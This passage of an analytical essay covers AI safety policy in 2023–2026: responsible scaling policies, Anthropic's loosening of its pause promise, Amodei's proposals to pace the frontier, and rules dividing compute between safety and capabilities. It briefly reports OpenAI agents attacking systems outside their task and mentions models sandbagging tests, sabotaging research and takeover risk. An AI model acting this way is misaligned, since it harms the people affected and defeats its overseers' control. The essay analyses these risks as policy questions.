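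MIRI hired people to write for the public and work on policy. Its remaining researchers on the mathematics of intelligent agents left that year. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt. MIRI researchers also drafted an international agreement that would cap the compute in training runs.

MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, which made pursuing a halt look like the better option even if the chance of achieving one was small. Someone who expects more from alignment research, or from AI systems that help with it, has less reason to make the same choice. The change also had a drawback, since few groups had worked on alignment theory for as long as MIRI. If its forecast was too pessimistic, it gave up that work when it may have been most needed.

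### Promises to stop

Many other people in AI safety backed a compromise called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and promises to stop if a model gains one before the right safeguards are ready. For example, if a model could help a science student make a biological weapon, the company would have to make the model hard to misuse or steal before continuing. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped develop the idea, and Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023.

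A month later, Connor Leahy and Gabe complained that these policies were making a moratorium look extreme. Leahy ran Conjecture, the company that had criticised Christiano's defence of RLHF. He and Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly praised scaling policies because these seemed achievable. Opponents of a moratorium could then tell politicians that even safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue. ARC had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. According to Leahy and Gabe, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

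Leahy and Gabe called this silence lying, and some readers objected. One compared it with wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is dishonest only if the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at these organisations really thought all progress should stop. Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations, so nobody else can check this. Christiano himself wrote that month that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but that the world was not united behind that goal.

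The complaint about politics could be right even if everyone was honest, because a compromise can make the stronger demand look unreasonable. But a loud demand for a halt may also make a conditional promise seem moderate, and so easier for companies and governments to accept.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in an October 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought companies were more likely to agree to stop when a specific danger appeared than to stop immediately. He also thought a good policy would specify what they had to do before resuming. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish similar policies and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below limits they had set themselves.

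A conditional pause works only if the company can tell when the condition has been met and keeps its commitment to stop even when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic has had trouble with both.

### How Anthropic loosened its promise

In its first policy, Anthropic wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and described levels 2 and 3 in detail. It left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic (2026) lists the later revisions on its website, and the table gives the main ones.

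| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Kept the promise to have adequate safeguards before training or releasing a model. Allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. Added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. |
| March 2025 | Split that threshold in two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. |
| May 2025 | Narrowed the level 3 security standard, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. |
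| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever other companies do. |
| April 2026 | Stated more clearly that it remained free to pause if it wanted to. |

Some of the early hopes came true. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed to reach level 3, and it put the level 3 safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic does not list a pause in training among its policy's achievements.

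The thresholds were much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe. But passing those tests didn't show that someone could use a model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish. A company that isn't sure whether it has crossed a threshold will struggle to persuade its rivals to stop there.

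Anthropic gave two more reasons for the rewrite. It said that the American government had become more interested in winning the AI race than in safety, and that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to put in place. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

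Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also made Shah's argument about careful developers. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets safety goals that Anthropic will make public and grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review some of these reports.

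Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its main competitors have good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The first promise has the same limit as the earlier example, where a company eight months ahead could gain at most eight months. But both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing in secret. If Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is, or if one serious competitor is careless, neither promise applies.

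Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had broken its word. The employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might change the policy, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But they accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the promise as depending on other companies, and called the change "massive".

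Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on firm barriers to releasing models, but he preferred an open retreat to the company quietly breaking its promise later. That judgment is fair to Anthropic, but an open retreat doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise. A government that held off regulating in 2023 because companies had agreed to stop at dangerous thresholds would have seen the company with the best-known promise withdraw it less than three years later, before reaching the hardest thresholds.

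### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. The company reaches it when AI's help with research makes capabilities advance as far in one year as they normally would in two. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because research also takes compute and time for experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be sure.

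By summer, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was a very close call. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and grew out of ARC, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the confidential version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

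On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found the announcement only in a revised prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

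Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic withheld forecasts that METR had seen about future models. Anthropic said the information it removed could help other developers go faster. Zinner points out that it didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

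The policy didn't require Anthropic to stop. At this threshold, the company plans to:

- record all important AI development work and have AI look through the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems
- pursue ambitious research on security
- test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internals
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them
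- report on all this and have outside experts review the reports.

Some of this was already under way. Anthropic had launched its security projects by April. In October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In the November prospectus, the company said it was also "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current.

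The older policy, from 2024, was stricter. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before it could go on, though the company might have argued that no existing model had crossed it. Slowing down at this point would also conflict with Anthropic's business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as showing that the plan depends on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic told investors that without this it would lose to its rivals.

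On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the threshold concerns research inside the company, and Anthropic's researchers can use a model that the public can't. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted to slow it down and outlined a law that would make every leading developer do so.

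## The AI companies' 2026 call to slow down

When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, no leading AI company stopped. In 2026, many of the people who build the most capable models asked for a slower pace, though their requests differed. More than a thousand employees wanted governments to develop ways of slowing AI in case they were needed. Dario Amodei wanted developers to slow down immediately, and in November he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

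### From tools for slowing down to a slower pace

Recursive self-improvement was the main worry. In June 2026, Anthropic published a paper describing how it was starting to happen inside the company. The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that politics was too slow for AI, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, models had gone from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' code.

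In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. The "frontier" is the most capable models at any given time. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

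The signatories wrote that the world may need the option of buying time and doesn't yet have it, which is not a request to slow down. Someone who wanted AI development to continue at full speed for another year could have signed, as long as they also wanted the means to slow it down. Those means might include a way for one country to check that another had cut back its training runs.

The breadth of the request helps explain the range of signers, who included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and both former leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Their personal comments show more disagreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race if they were to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, thought pacing would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly. John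 Schulman hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, published an essay of his own in September. Around 12 September came the first direct call from the head of a leading company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He added that this didn't mean halting training. Companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders should confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

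1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
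3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would limit anyone's speed. Anthropic committed itself to the first and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Having evaluators in its offices doesn't slow a company down, but its promise to slow down would mean little if nobody could check whether it was kept.

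Sam Altman quickly replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, but he did not say how much the company would slow down.

### The accord at the White House

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the name for it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed on four layers of control:

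- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord has no legal force, though it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

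The accord did bring in companies that had made no promise like Anthropic's. It only partly overlaps with Amodei's first step, because an outside auditor might visit once a year, whereas an embedded evaluator would see how researchers work from day to day.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories read the accord very differently. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, as if the job were done. The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant.

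### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons for his September call for a slowdown. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

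METR has since found good evidence for the first reason, at least at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, used internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. The rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

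If METR's estimate is right, halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to that of 2024 and 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that safety research has sped up as much.

Amodei now supports slowing down, but he still thinks it "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if people spend it on alignment.

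Experience with earlier models partly supports him. Christiano found that most of the methods he had hoped to build on RLHF worked poorly on GPT-3 and became useful only with later models. Agents that do safety research for $22 an hour didn't exist in 2023. A month of alignment research probably achieves more now than it did then.

But the 2023 letter did propose using the time to write shared safety rules, arrange outside audits and set up regulators, none of which requires a model that can deceive anyone. Amodei's own first step is a form of outside audit. Companies could have started such audits in 2023 without pausing, and would now have three years' practice. His argument is therefore stronger against an early pause for alignment research than against early work on institutions.

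Another difficulty is that researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models than from this year's, so anyone who waits for the best models to study will always have a reason to wait longer. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing for slowing down now because the next models may be able to do catastrophic damage.

That danger also determines how much slowing he needs. If the critical level is 12 months away at the current pace, developers would have to go at half speed to gain an extra year. If it is 6 months away, they would have to go at a third of their current speed to gain one year, and at a fifth to gain two. Amodei says the slower progress would "still seem fast", which fits half speed much better than a fifth.

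His plan also depends on alignment being largely solvable with a year or two of careful work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make AI much more dangerous, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that doing everything competently and with moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence.

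### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, outlining a proposed American law. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This would cover unreleased models, which matters because a company can use them to build their successors.

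The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He doesn't think AI can do this yet, but it may be able to soon, and he thinks no company should allow it.

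He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals.

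Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how little a 14-day wait would gain. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If all progress stopped during a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days.

Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If they work half as fast with it as they would with the new one, a 14-day wait sets them back 7 days. The table gives the total delay over six generations for different waiting periods.

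| Research during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |
| Continues at half speed | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Continues at two-thirds speed | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Over six generations, 90-day waits would total about a year and a half. They would delay progress by a year only if research slowed to about a third of its normal speed or less during each wait, and they wouldn't delay it by two years even if research stopped completely. The waits alone therefore probably can't provide enough delay, and the rest would have to come from his fifth principle, a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole.

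A wait can be useful even if it delays progress by only a few days, because it gives evaluators a chance to examine a new model before that model starts shaping its successor. If the model has learned to hide its mistakes or sabotage research, catching this early could matter more than the delay. But fourteen days is a short time for this, and 90 days would allow much better tests.

The rule would also need a good definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could train many slightly better models, none different enough to trigger a wait. The rule would have to keep the new model out of ordinary programming work too, since much of that work improves the next model.

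Amodei wants the law to be a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz criticizes much else in the essay but strongly agrees on both points.

### What Anthropic did alone

Geoffrey Irving had observed that company heads only want to do things together. Anthropic's November announcements are a partial exception. For its next generation of models, the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It plans to use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect them better against theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

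Anthropic is pausing public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

Six weeks is a lot for a frontier company to give up, since Amodei says the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay uses up about 70% of its lead. With progress at twice its earlier rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2024. The loss will be smaller than this suggests, because researchers can improve their training methods while they wait and start in January with a better plan.

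The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay. If 100 people spend a year on safety and security, they add 100 person-years of work. A six-week delay gives each person already doing such work about 0.115 extra years before the next model, so almost 870 people would have to be doing it already for the delay to add as much. Moving capability researchers to this work also slows capabilities, provided that Anthropic doesn't hire replacements, so the transfer serves both framings.

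### Can a company race to the top?

Amodei calls his broader strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, then uses competition to spread them. He says the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

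AI companies can copy each other's safety commitments. Altman's promise to accept embedded evaluators came within about a day of Amodei's, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's scaling policy within a year of its publication. But companies can also copy each other in dropping commitments, and Anthropic has since withdrawn the central promise of its scaling policy.

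Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to join both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the standards at Anthropic's "top" are far too low. Since Amodei says the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could pursue it from second place.

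This disagreement can be tested by looking at what rivals copy from Anthropic. The race to the top is working if they mostly copy its safety practices, but if they mostly copy its speed, Anthropic would do more good by falling back a little. The six-week delay is a small step in that direction, though Amodei presents it as a sacrifice for safety rather than a change of strategy.

### Should companies stop altogether?

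Häggström compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he took Amodei to be proposing that they slow to 50 km/h, though he thought the only sensible response was to stop the car. After the November essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been a better figure for Amodei's proposal.

Slowing AI development helps if researchers can use the extra time to find out at what point it becomes too dangerous to continue. Amodei believes they can do this by studying current models, and he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Häggström thinks nobody understands the danger well enough to continue, even slowly. They therefore disagree mostly about what alignment research can achieve, and less about how valuable time is.

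Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also wants developers to stop altogether. This demand has led to an argument over whether a company should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Scott Alexander, a blogger, argued against it in November, while Mowshowitz, Buterin and Häggström argued for it. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

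If Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on, the direct delay could be no longer than Anthropic's lead, which is probably a few months at most. The case for SURA therefore depends mainly on raising awareness. Politicians would find it hard to dismiss a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that abandoned its main product. But the company would give up its influence over how the remaining companies build AI. Amodei rejects stopping partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

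Outside the companies, some campaigners are trying to avoid this choice by getting everyone to slow down together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI.

### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

A leading AI company has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise them if they hinder the company. Karpf noted in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay to its next models. OpenAI had put off its own listing until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions", though it was still seeking at least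 $30 billion from private investors.

Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on how lawmakers write it. Suppose company A is 60 days ahead of company B, and any company that advances the frontier must wait 90 days before using its new model for research. Sixty days later, B trains an equally good model. B hasn't advanced the frontier, so it can use its model at once, while A has to wait another 30 days. Under a rule like this, the leader would lose its advantage. If the rule instead covered every model above a fixed level of capability, both companies would wait and A would stay 60 days ahead.

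Amodei's position on liability also counts against the simplest version of the charge, because a company that only wanted protection would ask for a law that shielded it from lawsuits once it had complied. Karpf wrote before the November essay, but Amodei had already asked governments in September to impose evaluators on other companies.

Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay may later apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's investors pay them similar salaries, they won't be very independent either. Karpf thinks the arrangement could resemble that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company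 Enron.

METR's work in November supports both sides. METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, so it evidently isn't just a mouthpiece for the company. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A legal requirement, which Amodei now wants, could give evaluators the right to publish and stop the company from sending them away.

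Other people worry that a pause would end investment in AI. Companies spend enormous sums because they expect much better models, and without investment they might have to cut safety research too. The reaction to Anthropic's delay gives this fear little support so far. The company's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have judged that a six-week delay wouldn't hurt the company, or that regulation would help it. Either way, we don't know how they would respond to a pause of a year or more.

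### What the companies did after September

Companies kept releasing models that autumn after they or their senior researchers had called for a slower pace. The table lists major releases by the three leading developers. The dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and two reports by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

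| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Developers outside the White House accord also kept releasing models. Amazon released Ergo, whose weights anyone can download, on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

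These releases show no sign of a slower pace, and Anthropic released its best model to the public only three weeks before announcing that it had paused such releases. This doesn't prove that anyone was insincere. Companies had probably done much of the work on the releases before Amodei's first essay, and a slowdown that began in September might not affect releases until the following year. Amodei had also said that training should continue.

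The start of new training runs is a better measure, because a company has to decide on them now. Anthropic's move of its start date from November to January is a real but short delay. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

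## Rules that divide a company's computing power between capabilities and safety

When Anthropic put off its next training run, it also decided what to do with the extra time. A government that ordered a delay would have to decide whether to leave that choice to the company. In August 2026, shortly after the employees' statement on pacing, the AI Futures Project proposed American rules that would make much of the choice for it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options, which the group worked out in about a week and calls tentative:

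1. **A temporary pause.** Companies must use all their compute to serve customers, so they have none left for improving their models.
2. **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of a company's compute serves customers and at least 25% goes to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research.
3. **A nine-month rule.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
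4. **A risk cap.** Outside experts estimate how much each company adds to the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from humanity. The company must stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The group would start with the pause, which is the simplest to enforce, then pick either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, and work towards the risk cap. All the percentages are examples.

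### A company with 100 units of compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) formally tests such rules. It assumes that a leading company normally uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. For a company with 100 units of compute, the pause and the minimum shares would change the split as follows.

| | Customers | Safety research | Capabilities research |
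|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Pause | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum shares | 70 | 25 | 5 |

The pause also takes compute away from safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to let some safety research continue, but inspectors would then have to tell it apart from capabilities research. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Even during a pause, companies could build up training data for later, and their staff could find ways to run models more efficiently.

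The minimum shares fit both framings because they multiply safety compute by five and cut capabilities compute by 90%. The company also gets 25 more units of compute to sell to customers, which should make the rule easier for it to accept. But customers will use existing models more, so any danger from those models continues.

The real cut in capabilities research would be smaller. The AI Futures Project assumes that 25 units of safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 units of capabilities research. If safety research had the same effect before the rule, the company would go from the equivalent of 51 units of capabilities research to 10, a cut of about 80%.

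The rule also limits the share of compute, not the amount. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, it will have 1,000 units after about 20 months, and 5% of that is the 50 units it started with. So the government would have to keep adjusting the shares. The AI Futures Project wants it to base the adjustments on independent tests of the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this.

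Another loophole is that a company could sell an outside firm access to its models, then buy back training data the firm generated with them. This would count as serving a customer while helping to build the next model. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

A company that must devote 25 units of computing power to safety has a strong incentive to call its capabilities research safety research. A regulator would struggle to challenge the label, because the company knows far more about the work and much of it serves both purposes, as RLHF did. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea of a minimum for safety but sees obvious problems in defining what counts.

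The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with their safety compute, an idea it says Evan Hubinger of Anthropic inspired. An inspector would then mainly have to check that the company has published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

A company might use some of its safety compute to find a cheaper way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, it pays for all the research and its rivals get the method for free. It would then do better to use that compute for actual safety research, which at least makes its own models safer.

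The drawback is that companies won't want to use their best code and algorithms in experiments they have to publish, so their safety researchers may end up studying simplified or outdated systems. Findings from such systems may not carry over to commercial models, as Anthropic found with its weak-to-strong research.

The group suggests a compromise in which companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any progress on capabilities became public. The minimum would start at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would rise towards 25% if the system worked. A company could also meet the minimum by giving compute to safety nonprofits.

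Alternatively, a company could keep its research private while auditors checked that it was about safety and estimated how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights. The government would then adjust the minimum according to that gain. This would keep the research relevant, but it would again depend on the judgement that compulsory publication is meant to avoid.

Publication also doesn't prevent capability externalities. If a safety project happens to produce a better training method, publishing it gives it to every developer in the world, including the careless ones. This is one reason to require publication only for safety research while the United States acts alone. The group has proposed publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

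*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which discusses that larger proposal, argues that letting many outsiders examine companies' systems could lead to much better decisions about safety. Those better decisions might be worth giving up several years of slowdown. Full publication would also make it much easier for new companies to reach the frontier, which would spread power more widely but give regulators more developers to watch.

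### Keeping new models out of AI research

The nine-month rule resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, but it is at least three times as long. Its effect depends on how fast AI is advancing. If a company trains a new generation of models every three months, its researchers have to use one that is three generations old. With a new generation every two weeks, their model would be about 20 generations old. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research can therefore support the rule without expecting it to slow progress much.

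The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them, whereas researchers now get them first.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but exempting safety research would again give companies a reason to mislabel their work. Without an exemption, the automated safety researchers that Anthropic and others hope to use would also be nine months out of date. To address this, the group suggests combining the rule with a minimum for published safety research and forbidding AI-assisted safety research on the rest of the company's compute.

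A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is hard to say when a model's training ends. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without enough real-world experience of how well aligned the models are.

### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be the best of the four options if the government could run it well, and Mowshowitz is also most interested in it. Several outside organisations would get the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the risk from the company's work over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

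The company could then choose how to lower its risk. It could simply slow down, or it could accept the delay from using a safer but less efficient algorithm or withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. If it could show that its next model was safe, it could continue at full speed.

The group illustrates the risk cap with the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. It supposes that at full speed this period would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks the cap could lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. These figures are illustrative judgements rather than measurements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

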